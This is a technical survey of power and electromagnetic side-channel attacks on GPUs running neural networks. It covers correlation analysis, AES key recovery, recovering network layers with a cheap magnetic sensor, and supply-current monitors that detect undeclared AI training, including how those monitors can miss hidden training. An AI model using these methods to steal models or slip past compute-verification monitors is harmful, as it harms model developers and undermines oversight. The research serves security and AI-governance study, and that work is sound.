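# Electromagnetic and power side-channel attacks on GPUs running neural networks

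## How a GPU's work shows in its power draw and radiation

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations at once, and it is the usual hardware for neural networks. Like every electronic circuit, a GPU draws current and emits an electromagnetic field while it works, and both vary with the operations it performs and the numbers it processes. A side-channel attack measures physical effects like these to learn something that the device's owner or user meant to keep secret, and it does not require a flaw in the software.

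For a long time, side-channel attacks targeted encryption keys. Neural networks became a target because they grew valuable. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training one at up to tens of millions of dollars. Users are also at risk, since they may type medical or legal questions into a network.

### What a neural network computes

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which does a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds one more number b (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f:

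y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer of neurons passes its results to the next. In a dense layer, every neuron takes in all the results of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, common in image recognition, a small block of weights called a kernel slides across the image and computes the same kind of sum at every position. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the trained network on new input. Most of the attacks below observe inference.

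Language models do the same arithmetic on a larger scale. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token at a time (decode). Each pass through the layers ends in a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state. Multiplying it by a large matrix gives a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

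An attacker may want any of four things from such a computation:

- the architecture, meaning the number, type, order and dimensions of the layers, without the learned numbers;
- the weights, which together with the biases make up the network's parameters;
- the inputs, such as a user's photograph or prompt;
- the outputs, such as the generated text.

Architecture and weights are usually the developer's secrets, while inputs and outputs are the user's. A description of an architecture can fit on a page or so, whereas the largest models have billions to trillions of weights. The usual way to recover weights requires a known architecture and known inputs, and several ways to recover inputs require known weights, so a successful attack on one of the four is little evidence that the other three can be recovered.

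### The parts of a GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs consist of repeated processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The GPU in the Jetson Nano, a small computer for cameras and robots, has one SM. The GPU in its successor, the Jetson Orin Nano, has eight, and large GPUs have more than a hundred. A GPU program runs as many threads, each of which applies the same instructions to different numbers. The SM divides its threads into warps, groups of 32 that it runs together. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes four partitions inside each SM of the two Jetson chips. Each partition has its own registers and its own scheduler, which picks a ready warp every clock cycle.

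Registers are small stores that hold the numbers a GPU is using. On these GPUs, a register is 32 bits wide, enough for two 16-bit numbers or four 8-bit ones. Registers are important to attacks on weights because a new result overwrites an old one at a predictable point in the program. The results come from CUDA cores and Tensor Cores. CUDA cores are general-purpose arithmetic units; the Jetson Nano has 128 and the Orin Nano has 1,024. Tensor Cores are arithmetic units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. In the network that Horvath and colleagues tested for *Kraken*, a single instruction multiplied a 16 × 16 matrix of inputs by a 16 × 8 matrix of weights.

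Most of a network's weights stay in separate memory chips (DRAM) until an SM loads them. A clock signal times the work, running at 625 MHz on the Orin Nano in *BarraCUDA* and at 2,565 MHz or more on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Voltage regulators on the board switch current on and off, typically a few hundred thousand times a second, to convert the incoming supply to the low voltage the chip needs.

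### From switching transistors to a measurable signal

A chip is built from transistors, which *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, 1998) describes as voltage-controlled switches. Nearly all modern chips use CMOS technology, in which current ideally flows only when a circuit changes between 0 and 1. The clock determines when these changes can happen, and each one moves a small amount of charge that the power supply must deliver.

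The amount of charge that moves depends on both the operation and the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a processor that draws different amounts of power for adding and for loading a register because it uses a different circuit for each. Adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may also switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00. Confidential computing encrypts numbers on their way to the chip, but an arithmetic unit has to work on them unencrypted, so the charge it moves still depends on their values.

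The supply current is the sum of all this activity, and no instrument can directly pick out a single transistor's contribution, but statistical analysis of many measurements can. Kocher and colleagues recorded a smartcard 4,000 times while it encrypted random data, and sorted the measurements at one instant by the value of one bit that the card was computing. On the instrument's scale of 0 to 255, the average was 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a spread of about 10 units in each group. The two groups overlap too heavily for a single measurement to reliably show the bit's value. But random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. With some 2,000 in each group, the uncertainty in the difference falls to about a third of a unit, which makes the five-unit gap unmistakable. Far smaller gaps can be detected the same way with more measurements,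 which explains most of the large measurement counts in this field.

Every electric current produces a magnetic field that rises and falls with it. A changing magnetic field induces a voltage in a nearby loop of wire, so a small loop over a chip picks up a signal that tracks the currents beneath it.

Activity can also show up in a less direct way, and this one matters for measurements at a distance. Electronic boards contain strong, steady signals such as clocks. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, explain with the example of the DRAM clock how program activity comes to ride on them. When a program makes heavy use of memory, the clock drives a lot of switching and the board radiates strongly at the clock's frequency. When the program turns to work that needs little memory, the radiation at that frequency weakens. The strength of the clock signal therefore rises and falls with the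 program, as the strength of an AM radio wave rises and falls with the music. The clock is the carrier, and the activity modulates it. For a GPU, Horvath and colleagues write the received signal in *Kraken* as

s(t) = A(t) · cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the clock frequency, φ a constant phase, and A(t) the slowly changing strength that holds the information. A radio receiver tuned to f can strip away the fast oscillation and keep only A(t), which spares the attacker an expensive instrument that samples billions of times a second.

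Callan and colleagues found that voltage regulators also emit carriers: strong signals at their switching frequencies, usually 200 to 500 kHz, that followed the power consumption of the processor or memory the regulators supplied. They call this the equivalent of a power measurement from a distance. However, they tested ordinary processors and memory, and they found that the processor clock's signal was weak and did not change measurably with the processor's work. One has to measure a given GPU to find out which carriers it emits.

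### Supply line, probe and antenna

A trace is a recording of the power draw or electromagnetic signal over time during a computation. The classic way to record a power trace is to put a small resistor in the supply line and measure the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. *Differential Power Analysis*, the 1999 paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun that set out the technique of that name, gives the example of a one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second, which yields a trace of 5,000 points.

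A power measurement captures the combined draw of everything on the supply line, including every active SM and the memory interface. The components that smooth the supply also blur fast changes, so the sensor should sit close to the chip. A local electromagnetic probe can separate one region from its neighbours and follow faster changes. *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, a systematic investigation from 2002 by Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, describes power as giving a single aggregated view and the electromagnetic field as giving several, each with somewhat different information. However, a probe in the wrong place picks up little. The main probe in *BarraCUDA* registered no GPU signal on the surface of the Orin Nano's chip, but it did register one between capacitors beside the chip. In *Kraken*, which used a probe for higher frequencies, every active SM leaked weights, but a single SM did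 not necessarily leak all of them.

The distance of the sensor matters as well. In the near field, the region close to a source, a small probe picks up local activity. Beyond it, in the far field, an antenna receives a radiated wave in which the contributions of different places have merged. A common formula puts the boundary at

R = 2D² / λ

where D is the largest dimension of the radiating part and λ the wavelength. For the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues insert the 2.5 cm width of the chip and the 12 cm wavelength of its clock and arrive at about 1 cm. They add that the chip itself may not be what radiates, and the caveat is a large one, because D enters the formula squared. If a 30 cm length of circuit board did the radiating, the boundary would lie at 1.5 m.

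Modulated carriers can travel several metres. Agrawal and colleagues detected informative carriers up to forty feet (12 m) from a server with an encryption card, and a recording from fifteen feet showed the large-scale structure of the calculation.

### Reading numbers from traces

To recover a number from a trace, an attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts the signal's strength from the data. Two simple models cover most cases. The Hamming weight counts the bits set to 1, so the weight of 1011 is 3. The Hamming distance counts the bits that flip when one value replaces another, so the distance from 1011 to 1000 is 2. An attacker can use the Hamming distance for a register that receives a new value, and the Hamming weight for data lines that the chip resets to zero before each transfer, since the bits that flip are then exactly the bits set to 1.

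Correlation analysis puts such a model to work. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 3 and 5. If the weight were 3, the products would be 3, 9 and 15, with Hamming weights 2, 2 and 4. If it were 5, the products would be 5, 15 and 25, with Hamming weights 2, 4 and 3. A signal that is low in the first run, high in the second and in between in the third speaks for 5. A real attack does this for every possible value of the secret, over thousands or millions of traces, and measures the match with Pearson's correlation coefficient,

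ρ = cov(h, t) / (σₕσₜ)

where h stands for the predictions from one guess, t for the measurements at one instant, and the σ terms for their standard deviations. The guess with the highest correlation wins. Papers call the method CPA when they speak of power and CEMA when they speak of electromagnetic signals.

Differential power analysis is effective because it recovers a large secret in small pieces. A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but Kocher and colleagues recover each of its sixteen bytes separately, with 256 guesses per byte, from the same set of traces. An attack on a neural network recovers the weights one at a time in the same way, by following each neuron's running totals (partial sums).

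Researchers report progress as the candidate rank, or key rank, which is the true value's position in the list of guesses, with 0 meaning first. They usually take a rank that drops to 0 and stays there as they add traces as evidence of success. Computing the rank requires already knowing the true value, so a real attacker has to judge when to stop from which guess leads and by how much.

The fixed-versus-random test, which papers call TVLA, gives weaker evidence. The experimenter records one set of traces with, say, a weight held constant and another in which that weight changes at random, then compares the two sets at each instant using Welch's t-test. The statistic t is the difference between the two averages divided by its uncertainty, and an absolute value above 4.5 counts as a sign of leakage. By the same arithmetic, the smartcard bit above would score about 15. The test usually needs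 far fewer traces than correlation analysis, and it helps find the best place for the probe and the right moment in the trace. However, it doesn't recover the weight, so a paper that reports only a t value above the threshold has not extracted one. The test also responds to any difference, including differences that no attack can exploit, as Horvath and colleagues point out in *BarraCUDA*.

This test requires control of the weights, which an attacker does not have on a victim's device. The attacker therefore first uses a profiling device, a copy of the target hardware, to learn how the signal depends on the data. *BarraCUDA* used one to find when each weight leaks. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on labelled traces from a reference device and then applied it to unlabelled traces.

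### Smartcards and a microcontroller: the history

Power analysis began with smartcards, the chips in bank and phone cards. A smartcard takes its power from the reader, so whoever controls the reader can measure the supply. In June 1998 Kocher announced that his company had tried the attack on many smartcards and found all of them vulnerable. By the time of their 1999 paper, he and his colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products, and suitable recording equipment cost less than $400.

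Attacks on neural networks came about twenty years later. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked small networks on an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, both microcontrollers, the simple processors found in appliances. They opened the ATmega328P's package and held a near-field probe to the chip. Multiplications and activation functions looked so different in the trace that the neurons could be counted by eye. The duration of the activation function revealed its type. On average, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Layer boundaries were harder to see, and they found them by testing whether a neuron's signal correlated better with the inputs of one layer or of the next.

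To recover the weights, the researchers used correlation analysis with the Hamming weight model and 1,000 traces per case, assuming that each weight lay between −5 and 5. For a weight of 0.89, the analysis produced the wrong bit pattern, but that pattern represented 0.890625, which is close enough that the network would behave almost the same. Networks are easier targets than ciphers in this respect, because an attacker can usually use a slightly wrong weight but not a key with one wrong bit.

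*CSI Neural Network* also recovered a network's inputs from a single trace. Later work cites it as the precedent because of these results, but its conditions favored the attacker. The weight attack assumed known inputs and software without countermeasures. The input attack required full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, according to the survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021).

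### Why a GPU is harder to read

A microcontroller performs multiplications one at a time, in the same order and at nearly the same times in every run. A GPU runs hundreds or thousands of threads at once, so the bits that flip because of one weight are a tiny part of all the bits flipping, and the rest act as noise.

Timing is the other difficulty, because correlation analysis compares the same instant across many traces. Kocher and colleagues warned in 1999 that misaligned traces add a large amount of noise. A GPU's clock frequency varies, and on the RTX 4090 it jumped from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz under a heavier load. The warp scheduler also does not guarantee that a given warp runs in the same clock cycle each time, so the leakage of one weight spreads over several cycles. Horvath and colleagues aligned whole traces by stretching and compressing them in software, which helped to locate the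 leakage but also reduced it. For the attack itself, they therefore used the raw traces and aligned only the short section they needed. *Kraken* dealt with the variation in timing by averaging the signal over three to five clock cycles.

The measuring equipment must also be fast enough. The smartcard of 1999 ran at about 3.6 MHz, whereas on the Jetson boards Horvath and colleagues saw no leakage when they took fewer than five billion samples per second. They also had to work out the order in which the GPU adds up its products from the compiled program, since NVIDIA does not publish the code. Because of these difficulties, *BarraCUDA* needed up to 20 million traces for a single parameter, compared with 1,000 on the microcontroller.

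Parallel work can strengthen the signal as well as hide it. The threads of a warp often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment, so their contributions add up, and an attacker who models the whole warp instead of one thread gets a stronger match. The first proof that a GPU leaks data through its power draw came from an attack on the AES cipher that used a sensor in the supply line.

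## Measuring the supply current

A graphics card draws much of its current through a power cable. Researchers have measured that current either to extract an encryption key or to tell whether a GPU is training a neural network.

### An encryption key from a graphics card

AES, the most widely used cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. The 128-bit version uses ten rounds, each with its own 16-byte round key, and anyone who knows one round key can work out the original key. GPUs are well suited to AES because each thread can encrypt a separate block.

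Luo, Fei and colleagues (2015), in *Side-channel power analysis of a GPU AES implementation*, recovered all 16 bytes of the last round key from the power draw of an NVIDIA Tesla GPU. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to extract a block cipher's key from a GPU before. Three of the team, Mukherjee, Fei and Kaeli, later described a measurement of this kind in more detail in *GIPSim*. They used the classic method, placing a 0.1-ohm resistor in the external supply line of a K20c card. This requires interrupting the supply line, because the resistor has to become part of the circuit.

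According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018), irregular timing and parallel work hampered Luo and colleagues in 2015. At any instant, threads could be at different stages of the encryption, and the GPU's several SMs encrypted independently of one another. Luo and colleagues removed sources of noise such as the cooling fan, recorded more traces, and built a leakage model that predicts the GPU's power draw from the round key.

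They then used correlation analysis. In the last round of AES, each byte of the encrypted output depends on one byte of the round key and one entry in a lookup table. An attacker who has the output can therefore guess a key byte and calculate the values the threads would have handled if the guess were right. The threads share the key, so one guess gives a prediction for all of them. The attacker can search for each byte separately, as on the smartcard, so 4,096 guesses cover the whole key.

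The attack needs more traces when the blocks that the GPU encrypts together differ more from one another, probably because the threads' contributions to the current then partly cancel. The summed contribution of a warp's 32 threads varies 32 times as much as one thread's if they all handle the same data, but only √32, or about 5.7, times as much if their data are independent.

*GIPSim* provides further evidence for the kind of leakage model that such attacks rely on. For each type of instruction, Mukherjee and colleagues averaged 1,000 measurements at each Hamming distance and found that power rose linearly with the number of bits that flipped. Power also depended on which instruction came next. They used these averages to predict the power draw for ten input texts, and each prediction had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the measurement for the same text.

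Later attacks on AES confirmed that parallel execution is a weak defence. *Electro-magnetic Analysis of GPU-based AES Implementation* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2018) used electromagnetic traces instead of power traces. *How Does Strict Parallelism Affect Security?* (Gao, Zhou and Cheng, 2018) then attacked a version of AES without the table lookups and branches that make threads diverge, and recovered the key with less effort than expected. *A New Foe in GPUs* (2021) cites the many voltage converters on a GPU as one reason why power attacks on ciphers are difficult, but it reports that a few core parameters of a neural network are visible in the power draw when attacker and victim share a GPU.

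Before anyone had attacked a neural network this way, the 2015 experiment showed that differences of a few bits can be detected in the supply current of a card with many active threads. However, a cipher is a convenient target because its steps are public and its secret is 16 bytes long, whereas a network's architecture may itself be secret.

### Telling training from inference

Recognising what kind of work a GPU is doing is much easier. Interest in this comes from proposals for international agreements to restrict the training of large AI models. An inspector would have to check what a GPU is doing without relying on its operator's word. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified models from software readings of a GPU's power. These readings need no physical access, but an operator who controls the software could falsify them. An inspector's own sensor on the power cable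 avoids that problem.

Two studies from 2026 used a Rogowski coil as the sensor. This is a long, thin coil of wire bent into a loop that closes around a cable. Like the loop of a near-field probe, it picks up a voltage when the current changes:

V = M · dI/dt

Here I is the current, t is time, and M is a constant that depends on the shape of the coil. Adding up the voltage over time gives the changes in current. The coil clamps around the wires without cutting the cable. It must enclose only the wires that carry current in one direction, because the current flowing back would cancel the field. A steady current induces no voltage. The probe in both studies responded to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it recorded fluctuations in the current but did not measure the GPU's total consumption.

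In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped the probe to the supply of an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded training and inference on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, each sorting recordings by thresholds on features of the signal. The classifier first separated AI from other workloads, then training from inference. Its accuracy was 97% on models they had left out of the fitting.

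Training is recognisable because it has steps that inference lacks. Both begin with a forward pass, which takes data through the layers. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would leave the arithmetic units with less to do. The update appears in the traces as a short, deep dip in power.

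These patterns are slow, with most of the useful signal below about 20 kHz. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 samples per second. *BarraCUDA*'s attack on weights needed a rate more than 100,000 times as high.

### A model fitted only to permitted work

The random forest requires labelled examples of training, and it may fail on a kind of training that its examples did not cover. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead fitted a model only to the work that the operator had declared and flagged everything else, also using a single H200 NVL.

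Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 samples per second while the GPU trained a language model, ran it, did other calculations or sat idle. The permitted activities were idling, reading prompts (prefill) and generating tokens (decode). The analysis divides the recording into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers that describe how the current fluctuates but not its overall strength.

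The model is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees splits the permitted windows at random values of those 25 numbers until the windows are separated from one another. A typical window resembles many others, so it takes many splits to separate. An unusual window takes few. The number of splits can therefore serve as a score of how unusual a window is, and calculating it requires no example of forbidden work. Kimpson flags a window x if

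s(x) > τ

where s(x) is the score and τ is a threshold that 5% of the windows exceed in a separate set of permitted recordings. A single flagged window does not set off an alarm. For continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three out of five successive windows are flagged.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained undeclared training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that were recorded in full. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

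The monitor also raised just one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated tokens for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but the sample is so short that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 per hour, the upper end of Kimpson's 95% bound. The test day included no declared prefill, so the false-alarm rate for a busy server remains unknown.

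An alarm means that the GPU is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. Training and non-AI work both scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the scores could not be used to tell them apart. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, which overlapped slightly with the range for undeclared work. An inspector would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

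The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When these contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. An inspector would notice this mistake immediately, but a more dangerous one arose when Kimpson fitted the model to token generation alone and included idle recordings in the set that determines the threshold. The unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, with no false alarms to reveal the fault. Any training included in the recordings of permitted work can have the same effect. Kimpson therefore recommends regularly testing the monitor on known training. This test exposed the faulty version, which flagged only 0.17% of the training windows. However, a monitor can pass by detecting training that looks very different from permitted work and still miss subtler cases.

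A model fitted to recordings from one day may also work less well on other days. In a rougher check, Kimpson fitted a model to about four minutes of token generation. The model flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of token generation on other days. The main model, which used recordings from several days, did not have this problem over the five days of the study.

### The inspector and the spy

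A spy could clamp the same coil to the same cable and find out when a GPU is training a model, running one or sitting idle. But an inspector has an advantage, because the operator has to allow the probe, declare the work and let the inspector record it on the same chip that will be monitored. A spy would have to attach the probe in secret and probably prepare a classifier on a profiling device.

Such a classifier may not transfer well. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, fitted to different sets of their recordings, to the new traces. One version mistook every window of declared prefill for training, but the other mistook only 2.4%. Both studies used the same type of GPU, but their models and recording methods differed, so it is unclear which difference caused the errors.

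Recognising the kind of work a GPU is doing is also far from copying a model. A choice among training, inference and other work carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Kimpson's language model was tiny by current standards, but its 168 million parameters would take up 2.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. The 25 numbers that describe five seconds of current can hold only a small fraction of that. Neither study tried to recover layers, weights or text. The architecture is a more realistic target than the weights, and other researchers have recovered layers with a small induction sensor on a GPU's power cable.

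Communications of the ACM reports that a team including Jun Han of Yonsei University collected the magnetic signatures of 14 popular NVIDIA and AMD GPUs to detect secret cryptocurrency mining. The aim is similar to Kimpson's, to help a machine's owner find out whether it is doing unauthorised work. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes an external instrument for energy research that measures the power draw of the GPU, the processor and the motherboard separately, more than 400 times a second. Its users can match the power draw to phases such as training and inference, but they already know which phase is running, so their measurements do not test whether an outsider could recognise it.

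### Several GPUs behind one supply

Gargiulo and Kulp, like Kimpson, put one probe on one H200 NVL. The probe measured only the current in the card's auxiliary power cable, not the current that the card draws through its motherboard slot. Large models train on many GPUs at once, and a sensor further up the supply would measure their combined current. Kimpson did not test this arrangement.

If one GPU trains while its neighbours do other work, their fluctuations may mask the dips that mark its optimizer updates, and filtering in the power supplies may weaken those dips further. If all the GPUs work on the same training run in step, their dips may coincide and become easier to detect. Kimpson cites simulations of a data centre's power draw in which a detector found training hidden among declared inference. Simulated traces are weak evidence, though, because the outcome depends on how much of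 each GPU's signal real power supplies let through, which someone would have to measure on real hardware.

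## Recovering a network's layers at close range

A GPU's supply current can reveal the architecture of the network it is running, as well as the kind of work it is doing. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) worked out a network's architecture from a single run by holding a magnetic sensor that costs about $3 against a graphics card's power cable. Newer attacks that work from several metres away or also recover weights have superseded this result, but it remains important as a first step towards recovering the weights.

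### What the sensor picks up

A GPU runs a network one operation at a time. An operation might be a convolution, an activation function or pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small patch. All threads have to finish one operation before the next begins, so the GPU briefly has little to do and its current drops sharply. These drops mark the boundaries between operations in the sensor's signal. Between the drops, the signal's strength and shape depend on the operation, and Maia and colleagues could tell different operations apart by eye.

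The sensor's output is proportional to the magnetic field around the cable, so it follows the current itself, unlike the output of a Rogowski coil. The sensor can sit anywhere along the cable, but it must be within a few millimetres of it and always face the same way, because turning it over reverses the sign of the signal. The sensor's $3 price does not include the card that digitises the readings.

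At 47,000 readings per second, one reading covers about 21 microseconds. A GPU does many millions of multiplications in that time, so the effects of individual numbers probably average out. Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the data's values.

To get a clear signal, the attacker has to submit enough images at once to keep many of the GPU's cores busy. For networks designed for the ImageNet photo collection, a batch of 64 to 96 images was suitable. The images can be of anything, and the attacker doesn't need to see the network's outputs or run software on the victim's machine. Maia and colleagues do assume that the attacker knows the image dimensions and batch size. The attacker needs to know the batch size only to recover the layers' dimensions, not their types and order.

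### From readings to a list of layers

The attacker first trains a classifier on a profiling device. Maia and colleagues used 500 networks totaling 70,933 steps. Some were random designs, and others were variants of VGG and ResNet, two families of image-recognition networks. The researchers labeled the recordings using the deep-learning software's log of when each step ran. Because the sensor and the GPU had separate clocks, they ran a short burst of intense calculation before each network and used the resulting spike to line up the recordings with the log.

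The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence in order and carries information from one element to the next. It processes the signal in both directions, so it can use what comes before and after each reading to help label it. This context helps because some steps tend to follow others, as pooling often follows convolutions.

The classifier might label forty readings in a row as convolution, the next three as ReLU and the next five as pooling. Merging the repeats gives the sequence convolution, ReLU, pooling. The researchers then corrected sequences that made no sense, such as pooling before an activation function, and removed any activation function that lasted longer than the convolution before it.

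A separate small network estimates each dimension of each type of layer. For a convolutional layer, these networks estimate the sizes of the input and output images, the width of the kernel, the stride (how many pixels the kernel moves at a time) and the padding (how many pixels the layer adds along each edge). Each network takes as input the duration and average signal levels of the layer's main step and of the step that follows. The second step helps because its workload tends to grow with the size of the layer's output.

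### Making neighbouring layers fit

In a test on 1,804 convolutional layers, the estimates were right 96 to 97% of the time. But if each of a layer's five values had an independent 97% chance of being right, all fifty values in ten layers would be right only about 22% of the time. The dimensions of a real network constrain one another, however, and Maia and colleagues used these constraints to correct the estimates.

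They searched for whole numbers xᵢ that stay as close as possible to the first estimates xᵢ*, by minimising

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

under several constraints. The output size of each layer must equal the input size of the next, and the input size of the first layer must match the images that the attacker submitted. A convolutional layer's output cannot be larger than its input. Kernel widths must be odd, which is a rule of thumb rather than a necessity. Finally, each convolutional layer must satisfy

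n_out = ⌊(n_in + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

where n_in and n_out are the input and output sizes, k is the kernel width, p the padding and s the stride. The dilation d is the spacing between the pixels that the kernel reads, usually 1, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Finding the best whole numbers under such constraints is called integer programming, and it is hard in general. Maia and colleagues simplified the problem by keeping the first estimates of s and d, which vary little in practice. Standard software can then solve it with more than 1,000 unknowns.

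Suppose an attacker submits images 32 pixels wide to a network with two convolutional layers, and both layers have a stride and dilation of 1. The formula then becomes n_out = n_in + 2p − k + 1. The first estimates are:

| Layer | Input size | Kernel width | Padding | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Second | 29 | 3 | 0 | 26 |

The first layer's output of 27 does not match the second layer's input of 29. Changing both to 28 adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the sum and satisfies every constraint, since 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 and 28 − 3 + 1 = 26. Changing the 29 to 27 would add 4 and require an even kernel width in the first layer, which would break the rule of thumb, so the solver returns 28.

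The solver can return an answer that is consistent but wrong. If both estimates had been 30 instead of 27 and 29, it would have kept 30 and given the first layer a pixel of padding that the real network lacks.

### Results on whole networks

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of the readings from the test networks correctly. Convolutions made up three quarters of these readings, so a classifier that labelled every reading a convolution would have scored 75%. The table gives the percentage of readings labelled correctly for each type of step. For the second column of results, the researchers trained the classifier on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another.

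| Step | Titan V | Second GTX 1080 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| LSTM (a recurrent layer) | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Addition of two results | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Batch normalisation (rescaling) | 95.5 | 94.4 |
| Dense layer | 79.6 | 96.9 |
| Pooling by maximum | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| Pooling by average | 76.0 | 87.4 |
| ReLU | 96.7 | 85.9 |
| ELU | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| Leaky ReLU | 57.8 | 80.1 |
| Sigmoid | 51.1 | 80.1 |
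| Tanh | 55.7 | 38.4 |

The last five rows are activation functions. They take little time, so the sensor records only a few readings of each, and the classifier often confused the less common ones. It also mislabelled some other steps as average pooling. On the Titan V, that label was correct for only 37% of the readings that received it.

An attacker wants the whole sequence of steps, and one wrong label in the middle of a convolution does no harm if the cleaning rules remove it. Maia and colleagues therefore scored each recovered sequence by counting the steps they would have to add, remove or change to correct it, then dividing by the number of steps in the real network. Of the 64 test networks, 40 scored zero, a perfect match. The average over all 64 was 0.118, so the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31.

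An error rate that high can reduce a network's accuracy. Maia and colleagues altered steps in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and trained each version. The original reached 82.2% accuracy, while the version with a distance of 0.28 reached 77.1%.

The researchers also tried the attack on larger, well-known networks. The original ResNet-101 scored 91.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Versions recovered from four GPUs (a Titan V, a Titan X, a GTX 1080 and a GTX 960) scored between 91.4% and 91.9% after training on the same images. However, the four original ResNets in this test had between 18 and 101 layers and all scored between 90.9% and 92.8%, so a network with the wrong number of layers might have done just as well. The recovered versions of AlexNet beat the original by more than three percentage points on every GPU, which suggests they were not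 exact copies.

The signal also does not show how the steps are connected. It gives the order in which they run, but a step may take its input from a much earlier one. In ResNets, for example, shortcuts carry a result past several steps and then add it back in. Maia and colleagues assumed that a network is essentially a chain and did not attempt designs with complicated branches.

### Moving to another GPU

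The classifier, trained on one GTX 1080 card, correctly labelled 94.5% of the readings from a second, although the two cards were in computers with different processors and memory. An attacker can therefore buy the same model of card as the victim's and train the classifier on it.

The attack was less accurate on GPUs missing from the training data. The researchers took six cards from the GTX 900 and 1000 series and tested each with a classifier trained only on other cards. Accuracy was 87 to 94% for the three versions of the GTX 1080, since the training data included other versions of the same card. It was 83% for the GTX 1070, 77% for the GTX 1060 and 61% for the older GTX 960. When the training data included all six cards, accuracy on the GTX 960 rose to 96.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's GPU could therefore train on many GPU models, provided the victim's is among them.

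A software update can also change how the GPU carries out a step. Maia and colleagues kept the versions of the operating system, NVIDIA's CUDA software and the deep-learning software constant. Some programs combine steps to save time, such as a dense layer and the rescaling after it, and the classifier would need training examples of these combined steps.

In computers with several GPUs, the sensor could isolate one card as long as the power cables were more than 7 mm apart.

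### Fooling the hidden model

A stolen architecture can help an attacker make a network misclassify images. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause a network to give the wrong answer. These changes are easiest to calculate with full access to the network. An attacker without access can train a substitute, calculate changes that fool it and hope they also fool the target. This works better when the two networks are similar.

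Maia and colleagues trained substitute networks with the recovered architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested adversarial examples from these substitutes on six target networks, with 5,000 attempts for each. For comparison, they also tested substitutes with each target's exact architecture and with the architectures of the other five targets. The table gives success rates in percent. Ranges cover the architectures recovered from the four GPUs.

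| Target | Recovered architecture | Exact architecture | Best of the other five | Worst of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98–99 | 98 | 97 | 10 |
| ResNet-34 | 91–94 | 92 | 91 | 10 |
| ResNet-101 | 84–91 | 93 | 82 | 10 |
| VGG-11 | 62–65 | 60 | 54 | 12 |
| VGG-16 | 55–77 | 74 | 87 | 10 |
| AlexNet | 57–68 | 63 | 40 | 30 |

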